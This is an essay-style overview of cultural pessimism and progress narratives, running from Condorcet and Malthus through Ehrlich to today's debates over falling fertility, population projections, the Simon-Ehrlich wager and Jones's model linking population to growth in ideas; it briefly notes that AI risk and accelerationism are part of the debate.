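# Cultural pessimism and progress narratives in debates over population, growth and technology

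## What the two outlooks claim

Cultural pessimism is the view that a civilisation is declining because of its own values or institutions. A progress narrative is an account in which growing knowledge has improved human life and can keep improving it. People have argued over these two outlooks since at least the French Revolution. Today the debate is about falling birth rates, the pace of economic growth, and technology, most recently artificial intelligence (AI).

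The two outlooks have often coexisted in the same society. FARSIGHT's *Faith in Progress Has Lost its Footing*, an essay from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, calls belief in progress and fear of collapse a "dual obsession" of the West. Edward Gibbon wrote his history of Rome's fall while Britain was rising to empire, and Oswald Spengler declared the West in decline at the height of German imperial ambition. Pessimism now seems to be the more common outlook, at least in rich countries. FARSIGHT cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 36 countries in which a median of 57 per cent expected the next generation to end up worse off than their parents and 34 per cent expected it to do better.

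Those answers concern living standards, though, and don't include reasons. A German might expect his children to be poorer because the population is ageing, without believing that German values have decayed. So the poll is weak evidence of cultural pessimism.

### Four questions under two labels

Each label bundles together answers to four separate questions. Birth rates make a convenient example.

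- What is the trend? Demographers usually answer with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. They compare it with the replacement rate, the total fertility rate at which a population keeps its size in the long run, about 2.1 where mortality is low.
- What causes it? Contraception, schooling, dear housing and the loss of religion are among the candidates, and only some of these are faults in a society's values or institutions.
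- Is it bad? That depends on what one counts, and on how one weighs pensions against wildlife, say.
- What should anyone do about it? A government could pay parents, admit migrants or simply wait.

Suppose a conservationist expects the world's population to shrink in her grandchildren's lifetime. She thinks women with schooling and contraception want small families, is glad because this will help the forests, and would not intervene. She agrees with the gloomiest writers on population about the trend but disagrees with them about almost everything else. Calling her an optimist or a pessimist would leave out most of what she believes.

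Bundling claims together also weakens arguments. A graph of falling births is evidence of the trend, but by itself it doesn't show that secular values caused the fall or that anyone is worse off for it. Yet a reader who accepts the graph can easily feel that he has accepted the other claims too. Hopeful writers benefit from the same confusion when they use a graph of falling child mortality in place of an argument that it will keep falling.

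Productivity is output per unit of input, such as an hour of work. Economists often use total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, as a rough measure of technology. Stagnation is a lasting slowdown in the growth of technology and living standards, and it need not involve a fall in either. If income growth drops from 2 per cent a year to 1, people still get richer, but incomes take about 70 years to double instead of 35. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth. Steady growth of 2 per cent a year is not acceleration, even though the absolute gain gets larger each year.

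Progress narratives also differ in how much they promise. Hegel and Marx thought that history had a goal and would reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Kant thought only that improvement was possible, given human reason and suitable institutions. World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage did much to discredit the stronger belief, and according to the encyclopedia, recent philosophers are converging on a modest idea of progress as possible, local and non-linear. This version is easier to defend partly because it forecasts so little. A terrible century can refute the claim that progress is inevitable without showing that progress is impossible. To be useful in an argument about the future, the claim that progress can continue needs a mechanism, which evidence can test.

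### Condorcet and Malthus

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the Jacobins. It appeared in 1795, a year after his death. Baker (2004), in *On Condorcet's "Sketch"*, thinks it may be the most influential statement of the idea of progress ever written. In a note to his translation of the *Sketch* (2004), Baker warns that the French word for "perfectibility" meant a capacity to improve more than the attainment of perfection.

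In the closing chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet answered the objection that a mind of fixed size must one day fill up. He argued that knowledge can keep growing without any change in the brain. As facts accumulate, people sort them under more general facts and find better instruments and more precise language, so people of ordinary ability can do what once took the most laborious effort. He added that even in the most enlightened countries hardly one in fifty talented people got the schooling they needed, so general education would greatly increase the number of discoverers. He concluded that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes".

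Condorcet argued that better knowledge would let a smaller piece of land feed more people with less work. With more food, the population would grow with each generation, and he himself raised the possibility that people might eventually outgrow their food supply. They could then sink back into barbarism or alternate forever between good times and bad. He gave two replies. First, that date was very remote, and nobody could guess what people would know by then about turning raw matter into food. Second, well before then, reason would have taught parents that their duty to future generations is to make them happy, not just numerous, so they would voluntarily keep the population below the limit.

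Condorcet thought that some of the peoples he called savage would dwindle, and might vanish, as "civilized nations" pushed them back. He counted this among the consequences of Europe's progress. Someone could accept his whole account of how knowledge grows and still strongly disagree with him about whether the result was good.

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, replied to Condorcet by name in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He assumed that people will always need food and that the passion between the sexes will not fade. He argued that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, as the American one had, while food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years. He put Britain's population at 7 million. After *n* periods of 25 years, it would be 7 × 2ⁿ million, with food for 7 × (1 + *n*) million, so after a century there would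 be 112 million people and food for 35 million. Since nobody can live without food, he reasoned, something must constantly hold the population down, and he identified misery and vice as the checks.

On this view Condorcet's remote date had arrived long ago and would never pass. Any improvement in the lot of the poor would bring more children, and more children would cancel the improvement. Malthus had no patience with the promise of voluntary restraint either. He took it to mean promiscuity or contraception and counted both as vice. (His second edition, in 1803, made room for late marriage and chastity, which softened the argument a good deal.)

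Malthus's argument depends almost entirely on the two growth rates, and he had good evidence for only one of them. The American population had doubled about as fast as he said. His assumption that food production would grow in a straight line was a guess, which he thought generous. The world then held roughly one billion people. It now holds more than eight billion, who are on the whole better fed, and people in the richest countries tend to have few children, whereas his reasoning would predict many. Condorcet guessed better on both points. Malthus may still have been right about most of history before his own time, and a finite planet presumably has some limit, which Condorcet did not deny. But while Condorcet explained why parents would avoid having too many children, he gave no reason why they would have enough to keep a population from shrinking.

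### From too many people to too few

For most of the next two centuries the gap hardly mattered, because numbers kept rising. The best-known modern version of Malthus's fear came from the entomologist Paul Ehrlich. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that other scientists knew him mainly for his work on butterflies and plants. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was lost. The book sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

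Ehrlich based his argument on doubling times. The human population had once taken about a thousand years to double, then 200, then 80, and by 1970 it was on course to double in 35. This was acceleration in the strict sense, since the growth rate itself was rising. Doubling every 35 years corresponds to steady growth of 2 per cent a year, and 900 years of it would put about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth, sea included. Ehrlich called the assumption of such prolonged growth absurd, and used it to show that growth has to stop at some time, through fewer births or more deaths.

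That much is sound, but it does not include a date, and Ehrlich gave one. He wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve every year of the 1970s, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He wanted population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

The world death rate fell. Large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, according to Our World in Data figures cited in Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile essay published a week after Ehrlich's death. The comparison makes the later decade look somewhat better than it should. Much of the 1960s toll came from the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, for which government policy was mostly to blame, and the count omits the slower deaths from malnutrition that Ehrlich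 may have had partly in mind. The forecast was badly wrong even with generous allowance for both.

Ehrlich's forecast went wrong because farmers raised yields much faster than he expected and families shrank. He knew that population growth had slowed in the rich countries as they industrialized, a change known as the demographic transition. But he saw "no sign" of it in the poor countries, and he thought that even after it populations would keep doubling about every seventy years. He compared optimists who cheered falling birth rates to a man who records five below zero on 21 December and three below on the 22nd, and concludes that spring is coming. In fact, the growth rate of world population had already peaked in the 1960s. India, whose crowds he describes at the start of his first chapter, now has a total fertility rate below replacement.

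In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) made a more careful case. Working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal international group of scientists, officials and industrialists, they built a computer model of how population, food production, industry, pollution and resource depletion affect one another. They concluded that if the growth trends continued "unchanged", the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industrial capacity would then most probably fall suddenly and uncontrollably. They also concluded that people could alter the trends and settle into a "global equilibrium" that met everyone's basic needs.

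*The Limits to Growth* made a conditional forecast that runs until 2072, so critics who treat it as another failed prophecy have misread it. Its defenders cannot call it a success either, because population growth has slowed so much since 1972 that one of the conditions no longer holds. In terms of the four questions, Meadows and colleagues were pessimistic about the trend but hopeful about the remedy, and the causes in their model were physical and economic. They were not cultural pessimists in the strict sense, and neither was Malthus. Ehrlich did hope for a change of values, but mainly as a way to reduce births.

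The fear of too few people rests on the same arithmetic, applied to decline. If the total fertility rate stays at *f*, each generation is roughly *f*/2.1 times the size of the one before. At a rate of 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the last, and after three generations about 30 per cent of the original number is left. The worry is partly that there will be too few workers to support the retired, and partly that fewer people may have fewer ideas. The economist Julian Simon, who won a well-known bet against Ehrlich over metal prices, had made the corresponding case for population growth, arguing that more people produce more ideas.

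As the worry shifted from too many births to too few, the supposed cause changed too. Malthus and Ehrlich treated a high birth rate as what happens if nobody intervenes, and saw the danger in how many people the land can support. One can predict that a country will run out of food without accusing it of bad values. Births below replacement, by contrast, depend heavily on what people want and what stands in their way, so commentators suspect religion, schooling, marriage, status and the price of a home. Cultural pessimists therefore have much more to say about low birth rates than they had about crop yields. Many people who share Ehrlich's concern for the environment, however, see falling birth rates as good news.

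Ehrlich's failure is only partial evidence that the new fear of falling birth rates will also prove wrong. Projections of today's birth rates over several centuries are unreliable, whether they show population growth or decline. But the famines Ehrlich predicted failed to arrive for identifiable reasons, and one of them, smaller families, is what now worries people. His failure therefore gives no grounds for expecting births to recover.

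### Why AI entered the dispute

AI matters to this dispute because machines that can do research and other work that now needs people could make up for a shrinking workforce and slow productivity growth. It also matters because it could bring existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. FARSIGHT lists "AI doomerism" beside fears of birthrate collapse and cultural nostalgia as signs of a pessimistic era, which again treats separate questions as one. People who think AI might kill everyone usually expect the technology to become far more powerful rather than stagnate. AI safety advocates want precautions against severe harm from advanced AI, though they disagree on which. Accelerationists want faster development of AI and other technology, with few restrictions. The two groups' expectations for technology are often closer to each other than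 to those of people who expect it to stall. Two arguments against precaution draw on the older dispute about decline. One is that a declining civilisation should accept more AI risk, which holds only if the decline is real and AI would help to reverse it. The other is that people who warn about AI prefer what the writer Virginia Postrel calls stasis, a controlled and stable order, to dynamism, open-ended trial and error. This second argument is about what people want, so it could be wrong even if every forecast of decline were true.

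## Falling birth rates and a shrinking population

The fall in births is the best documented of the declines that pessimists point to. The world's total fertility rate has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to 2.2, according to the United Nations Population Fund's *State of World Population 2026*. South Korea's rate has risen for two years in a row but is still only about 0.8 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). China's is about 1 or slightly less. The United States is at a record low of 1.6 (Chamie, 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*). India's rate has fallen just below replacement, to 1.98, according to World Bank figures used in *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026).

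Nigeria's fertility rate is much higher, somewhere between 4 and 5 births per woman. According to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, the UN projected 7.7 million births in Nigeria for 2026 and 8.6 million in China, which has about six times as many people. The Nigerian numbers are shaky because the country last held a census in 2006–07, as Engelman (2026) notes in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*. Engelman adds that India's last census was in 2011 and that only about a quarter of the world's countries have held one since 2020.

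It is hard to tell whether the world as a whole has dropped below replacement, because the global fertility rate is now roughly equal to the replacement rate of about 2.2 births per woman, a figure raised by higher mortality in poor countries. *Terra Incognita*, by the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), argues that humanity is probably already below replacement, while the UN's central projection has fertility falling below it in a decade or two. Better data may move the date by a few years, but the decline in fertility isn't in dispute.

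### Where the projections part

The central projection in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* has the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The report gives an 80 per cent probability of a peak within this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The 2024 edition is still the newest because budget cuts delayed the revision due in 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

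Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, thirty years sooner and 1.3 billion lower than in the UN's central projection. Their methods are closer to the UN's than those numbers suggest. Fernández-Villaverde told the journalist Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that his forecast nearly matches the UN's low-fertility scenario. He and Norrick disagree with the UN about which scenario should be the central one.

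Recent birth counts favour the lower projection. Aris relays a count from *Terra Incognita* in which 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The UN had projected 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but there were 230,000. Still, the UN has a good record on the world total. In 1984, when fewer than 5 billion people were alive, it forecast to within a few months when the population would reach 8 billion, as [Re]Group points out. Errors for individual countries can cancel out in the world total, but not if nearly all of them are in the same direction.

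Fernández-Villaverde suspects that institutional pride makes an agency that spent decades warning of a population bomb reluctant to change its story. That is hard to test, but the way the UN's model handles recovery is much easier to check, and *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) does so. Once a country has completed its transition to small families, the model moves its projected fertility rate towards a long-run level that depends partly on countries where fertility has already recovered. The modellers originally estimated this phase from 21 such countries, 19 of them European.

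Most of those recoveries did not last. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had seen rates below 1.5. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of the 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

Ciganda and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without assuming that fertility would recover. The network uses twelve years of a country's fertility rates to forecast the next fifteen. They tested it by withholding all data after 1995, then 2000, then 2006. It was as accurate as the UN's model overall and more accurate where fertility was already very low. It forecasts that, through 2038, rates will rise slightly in countries well below 1.5 children per woman and fall in countries above that level, so very low fertility will become more common but not much lower. This is fairly good evidence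 that the UN's central projection is too high for the next decade or so, but it is little help in judging the projection for the 2080s.

### How fast a population shrinks

If the total fertility rate stays at *f* and a generation lasts 30 years, annual births after *t* years will be (*f*/2.1)^(*t*/30) times today's number. At a rate of 1.5, each generation is about 71 per cent the size of the last. Births then fall by about 1.1 per cent a year and halve in about 62 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.714 ≈ 2.06 generations).

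Small differences in the rate matter a great deal. The last column of the table shows where Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick tentatively expect the rate to settle in different societies.

| Total fertility rate | Size of each generation relative to the last | Years for births to halve | Annual fall | Where they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 135 | 0.5% | Very religious societies |
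| 1.5 | 71% | 62 | 1.1% | Northern Europe |
| 1.2 | 57% | 37 | 1.8% | Latin America |
| 1.0 | 48% | 28 | 2.4% | East Asia |

Changes in total population lag behind changes in births, an effect demographers call momentum. A couple with one child have not replaced themselves, but the family has still grown if their own parents are alive. World births peaked in 2012, at 146 million, and the population is still rising because the people born in the decades of large families have not yet died. Momentum can also prolong a decline. If fertility returned to replacement level after two generations of very low rates, the population would keep shrinking for decades because there would be few women of childbearing age.

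None of this is a forecast, because nobody knows whether a rate will stay the same for a century. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the research institute IIASA, extends four standard scenarios to 2300. In the central one, where the world settles at 1.75 children per woman, the population peaks around 2080 and falls only 2.4 per cent by 2100. By 2300 it is about 4.2 billion, roughly the same as in the late 1970s. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion in 2300. The largest projection is only 1.6 times the smallest in 2100 but about 16 times the smallest in 2300, purely because the scenarios make different assumptions about births.

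### Why people have fewer children

Birth rates have fallen in two stages. The first took families from six or seven children to about two, and the standard account explains it well. More children survived, women gained schooling and paid work, contraception spread, and people left farms, where children's labour had been useful. The second stage, from about two towards one, is much harder to explain. Fernández-Villaverde, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the first, told Thompson that in 2001 he would have guessed a rate of 1.7 or 1.8 for Colombia in 2026, and the actual figure is about 1.1. The United States already had contraception, a service economy and women with careers in 2000, when its rate was about 1.9, so those things alone can't explain the drop since then.

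The second fall has also come in unexpected places. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest declines in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Citing figures from memory, Fernández-Villaverde says Guatemala's fertility rate fell from 3.9 to under 2 children per woman in about twenty years.

**Cost and housing.** Homes are expensive by historical standards in many countries, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick call the net effect on births ambiguous, because high prices make owners richer as well as renters poorer. Cash hasn't helped much where governments have tried it. Singapore committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate had fallen to 0.87 from 1.24 a decade earlier, though births might have fallen further without earlier payments. Money may also matter less than what parents think a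 child requires. Fernández-Villaverde describes an educational arms race, worst in China, South Korea and Japan, in which parents expect to pay for many years of schooling and young adults spend those years in school. On this account, people can get richer and still feel less able to afford a child, because what they think a child requires rises with their income.

**Women's opportunities.** Shops and offices employ women more readily than farms and factories did, so a young woman with a decent job can turn down a marriage that would make her do all the housework. Fernández-Villaverde thinks this matters most where women's position in society has changed but men's habits at home have not, as in South Korea and much of Latin America. Northern European couples share housework more equally than South Korean couples and have more children, which fits this explanation reasonably well. But the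 comparison covers only a few regions, which differ in many other ways, and northern Europe's fertility is also below replacement.

The social scientist Alice Evans blames falling birth rates on a global "relationship recession", in which people move their lives online and pair off less. Having fewer couples would mainly increase the number of childless women. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that lifetime childlessness has risen, but that parents are also having smaller families. A shortage of couples is therefore probably part of the explanation, and it could be a larger part than the childlessness figures imply, since people who pair off late have less time for a second or third child.

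**Phones and social media.** Fernández-Villaverde summarised the trend in a talk, quoted by Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, as having accelerated around 2014. That is about when smartphones became common in much of the world. Phones could act by replacing evenings out, or by showing a young woman in a conservative town how people live in New York. The trouble is that births were falling long before. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950, splitting each country's fertility into a component common to all and a trend of its own. The common component peaked in 1978. Today's declines come from the separate national trends, of which 219 point down and none has levelled off. They conclude that phones speed up the fall more than they cause it. (Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026)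 takes the 1978 date as a hint that birth control did more than people now admit, with a lag.)

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick settle on changed norms as an explanation for falling birth rates, though "more by elimination than by conviction". The most striking evidence comes from China, where the share of young women in a national survey who wanted no children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023, according to a study that Thompson cites. A rise that large in eleven years may partly reflect a problem with the survey. Surveys in other rich countries, by contrast, have tended to find that people on average want slightly more than two children but have fewer. Saying that norms changed can also come close to restating the decline, since it doesn't explain why so many people changed their minds at once.

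Their own conjecture is "modernity itself", by which they mean a society of large organisations and formal credentials, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They add that children come in whole numbers, so modest changes in people's choices change the average a lot. If half of all women stop one child sooner, a fertility rate of 1.8 children per woman falls to 1.3. The conjecture is attractive because it covers every country, rich or poor. That breadth is also a weakness, since it is hard to think of a country today that could refute it.

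The proposed causes of falling birth rates give cultural pessimists only partial support. Some, such as an exhausting school system or men who do little housework, are social faults, but rarely the ones pessimists have in mind. Others, such as contraception and girls' schooling, are advances most people would refuse to give up. Changed norms come closest to the pessimists' claim, but the evidence for them is mostly that the other explanations don't fully explain the decline.

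### Will large families inherit the Earth?

The fall in birth rates may reverse on its own. If people who want many children pass that wish on, through genes or upbringing, each generation will contain more of them. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in 2019. They criticised the UN for assuming that fertility in countries with small families settles around a fixed long-run level. They replaced that level with heritable fertility and projected a larger world population than the UN did.

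A rough calculation, much simpler than theirs, shows how the mechanism works. The average child grows up in a larger family than the average woman has, because large families contribute more children. If family size has mean *m* and variance *v*, the mother of a randomly chosen child has *m* + *v*/*m* children on average. If the mean and variance are both 1.5, that is 2.5, one more than the mean. Suppose children inherit 15 per cent of their parents' deviation from the average, a figure within the range that studies of modern populations tend to report. Then the fertility rate rises by 0.15 per generation. The rate takes four generations, or about 120 years, to rise from 1.5 back to 2.1, and births fall by about 55 per cent in that time.

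That assumes nothing else pushes the rate down. In the United States it has fallen by about 0.3 since 2000, about twice the gain from selection, in less than one generation. An author of the 2019 paper, replying on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, accepted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would get back above replacement. But he argued that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture could keep outweighing selection, whose effects accumulate.

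Hanson doubts that selection will soon raise fertility. He finds it suspicious that selection is supposed to take effect now when it didn't during the long declines of Greece and Rome or the past few centuries of falling fertility. The Roman example is weak because, as a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out, historical demographers now think that the empire's population was roughly stationary and that only the elite limited their families. A stronger reply is that before reliable contraception, people who liked sex had children whether or not they wanted them, so a desire for children made little difference to how many they had. Now it makes a large difference, and selection on it could be much stronger than in the past. This weakens Hanson's point about the past few centuries but doesn't fully refute it.

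His scepticism is more persuasive about speed. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, double in number about every 22 years, and most of their children stay in the community. They make up roughly a thousandth of the American population. They would need about ten more doublings, or 220 years, to match today's total, and only if their families stayed as large and defections did not rise. Religion in general offers less protection against low fertility, with Iran at 1.44 births per woman and Türkiye at 1.42. Selection probably does limit how long the decline can last, but a limit two centuries away is little help in planning pensions, and Amish culture could change a great deal before then.

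### The case that nothing stops the fall

In *After the Spike* (2025), Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, make the case for worrying about population decline. The title refers to a graph of the human population over many thousands of years, which in their projections rises steeply, peaks and falls just as steeply. They calculate that if the whole world had the American birth rate of 1.6 children per woman, the population would peak at 10.2 billion around 2080. In a passage that The Dangerous Economist (2025) quotes, they insist that it would not then settle at six, four or two billion. At any steady rate below two, they write, "the slide down would continue indefinitely".

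No obvious force would stop a population from shrinking in the way Malthus expected hunger to stop one from growing, although many people assume that something will bring births back to two per woman. Couples do not consider the replacement rate when deciding whether to have another child. A smaller population might have cheaper houses and emptier roads, and people might respond by having larger families, but Japan has enough food and housing and its population keeps falling.

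Geruso and Spears's best evidence is the number of children women have had by the end of their fertile years. The total fertility rate is calculated from a single year's births, so it changes when women have children earlier or later, even if they end up having the same number. If women have 1.8 children each but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the rate is about 1.6. When the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 1.8 although families are no larger. A baby bonus can also raise the rate without making families larger, by bringing births forward. Where the lifetime number has fallen low, it has not rebounded, and policies to raise births have barely changed it, even when they had large effects on the annual figures.

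The baby boom is an awkward case for predictions of lasting population decline. Several Western countries, including Britain and Sweden, had annual fertility rates below two children per woman in the 1930s and well above two after the war. This shows that people's wishes can swing back, and that demographers may not see it coming. However, the boom lasted only about a generation, and nobody has shown that low fertility caused it. Spears and Geruso deny only that a falling population would set off a recovery by itself, so a recovery by luck would not contradict them. They present lasting decline as likely rather than certain, which seems right.

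Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in their chapter *With a Whimper* that a very small population would be more exposed to extinction, because it might not survive a disaster that a larger one could. In IIASA's central scenario, that danger would not arise until well after 2300. Their more immediate worry is that fewer people will produce fewer ideas, a claim that the economist Charles Jones has turned into a growth model.

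### The case for welcoming a smaller population

Nater (2026), in *Experts*, writes for Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich helped to found under another name, and thinks the alarm is unwarranted. She cites the demographers Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, and the economist Adair Turner. Part of the economic case is well established. When births first fall, there are fewer children for each worker, so parents and governments can spend more on each child. East Asia grew quickly during this period. But this advantage ends when the large generation born before the fall retires. A permanent gain has to come from better-educated workers or better machines. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) finds that places with lower birth rates developed more labour-saving technology and had faster productivity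 growth.

The environmental case for a smaller population is simpler, since fewer people use less energy, farmland and metal and leave more room for other species. Even Fernández-Villaverde, who worries about the decline, lists this first among its benefits. But Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, conclude that depopulation will come too late to meet today's climate challenge, because the population will keep growing for decades, while emissions have to fall. Consumption also matters more than the number of people. The German federal demographer Frank Swiaczny, interviewed in dpa's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, says that the richest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of resource use and the poorer half for less than a tenth. Birth rates are still high mostly in countries that use few resources.

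Neither point much weakens the case for wildlife. Habitat loss matters over centuries as well as decades, and a world of four billion people could leave far more land alone than a world of ten billion. But the decline won't stop at four billion just because environmentalists prefer that number. To hold the population there, people at that time would have to return to having about two children each, and their descendants would have to keep doing so. Spears and Geruso object to endless shrinking, which people who want a smaller but stable population also have reason to fear.

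## How fewer people could mean fewer ideas

Julian Simon thought a growing population raised living standards, because more people have more ideas. "Minds matter economically as much as, or more than, hands or mouths," he wrote in a 1994 essay that Bradley (2014) reprinted in *More People, Greater Wealth, More Resources, Healthier Environment*. Simon accepted that extra people cause problems. But a shortage raises the price of whatever is scarce, and the high price rewards anyone who finds a new deposit, a substitute or a way of using less. The solution then stays available to everybody. This is why he called people the ultimate resource. Elsewhere in the essay, he had in mind above all skilled and hopeful young people "endowed with liberty", so he did not think that only the number of people mattered.

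If Simon was right, a shrinking population should produce fewer ideas. How much harm that would do is a question for growth theory, and Simon's wager with Ehrlich provides little evidence about it.

### The wager

In 1980 Simon invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he liked and bet on their prices. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each metal and agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. If the $1,000 basket had risen in price, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The terms were generous to Ehrlich because a price cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so Simon could win at most $1,000, while his possible losses had no limit.

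All five metals became cheaper. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the price of copper fell by around 24 per cent, which cost Ehrlich $48, and the prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Hostile obituaries such as Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) still mention the sum.

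Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for him. These figures slightly overstate Ehrlich's advantage, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so the 99 bets contain only about ten separate decades, and because the data end with a steep rise in commodity prices. Counting each decade once, Our World in Data finds that the two men would have won roughly equally often. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, think Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his metals carefully.

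*Luck or insight*, published by Human Progress, a website sympathetic to Simon, measures the price of metals in hours of blue-collar work. On that measure, Simon wins 54.2 per cent of the time. This is an easier test for him because wages rose a great deal over the century, but it is arguably the right one if the question is whether people can afford more metal.

The prices since 1900 are much better evidence for Simon than the cheque. The world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as it did in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet the five metals cost roughly what they did then. Ehrlich expected growing demand to exhaust supplies, and for these metals it hasn't. But this doesn't show that population growth produced the better mining methods. A world with half as many people might have had fewer inventors but also less demand for copper, and ended up with the same price.

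In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second wager, a long list of bets mostly on the state of the environment. He refused them all because they weren't really about human well-being, according to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak found in *Care to Wager Again?* that the first decade favoured Ehrlich and Schneider on the measurable indicators. Both sides may have had a point, because people can live better while the air and soil get worse.

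### Jones's model

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives the link between people and ideas a mathematical form. He uses three equations:

- Y = A^σ N
- Ȧ/A = α N^λ A^(−β)
- N = N₀ e^(−ηt)

In the first equation, Y is output, N is the number of people and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and Jones sets it to 1, so A is measured in the same units as total factor productivity. If the population doubles and the stock of ideas stays the same, output doubles too and nobody is richer. Income per person equals A^σ, so in this model people get richer only when the stock of ideas grows. Each idea helps everyone at once because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, just as a thousand bakers can all use one recipe.

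The second equation gives the growth rate of ideas, which is the amount added in a year (Ȧ) divided by the existing stock. Everyone in the model works and occasionally has ideas. The constant α makes the equation match today's growth rate. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many people have twice as many ideas in a year, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the stock grows, with 0 meaning no harder. If β is 3 and λ is 1, then each time the stock doubles it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate.

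The third equation has the population shrinking at a constant rate η, starting from N₀ people today.

Models in which β is above zero are called semi-endogenous. In these models, ideas get harder to find, and lasting growth requires ever more research effort. For ideas to grow at a steady rate, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the long-run growth rate is λ/β times the rate of population growth. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, a population that grows by 1 per cent a year supports income growth of 0.375 per cent a year indefinitely. If the population is constant, income still grows without limit, though ever more slowly, but if the population shrinks, income can never rise above a fixed level.

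If the population falls by 1 per cent a year for ever, the total number of years that people will live from now on is finite. It equals today's population divided by the rate of decline (N₀/η), which is as many person-years as today's population would live in a century. All the thinking people do from now on would therefore amount to only about a hundred years' worth at today's level of effort.

### Where income levels off

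Suppose that productivity now grows by 1 per cent a year, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and ideas get no harder to find (β = 0 and λ = 1). Each year's worth of today's effort then raises income by 1 per cent, and about a hundred such years remain. Writing *g* for today's growth rate, the final level of income relative to today's is

e^(g/η) = e¹ ≈ 2.7.

If ideas do get harder to find, the same effort buys less. What now rises in a straight line with effort is A^β, and the final level is

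(1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ), where γ = λσ/β.

Jones takes his values for λ and β from a study of research productivity that he co-wrote with the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the formula gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, it gives about 1.9. So income ends up 60 to 90 per cent above today's.

The faster the population shrinks, the lower the final level. The table applies Jones's formulas to other rates of decline, with productivity growth starting at 1 per cent in every case. The fertility rates assume 30-year generations.

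| Population falls each year by | Fertility rate that would cause this | Final income relative to today's, if ideas get no harder to find | Final income if λ = 0.75, β = 2 | Final income if λ = 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 7.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.0% | 1.55 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.4% | 1.0 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

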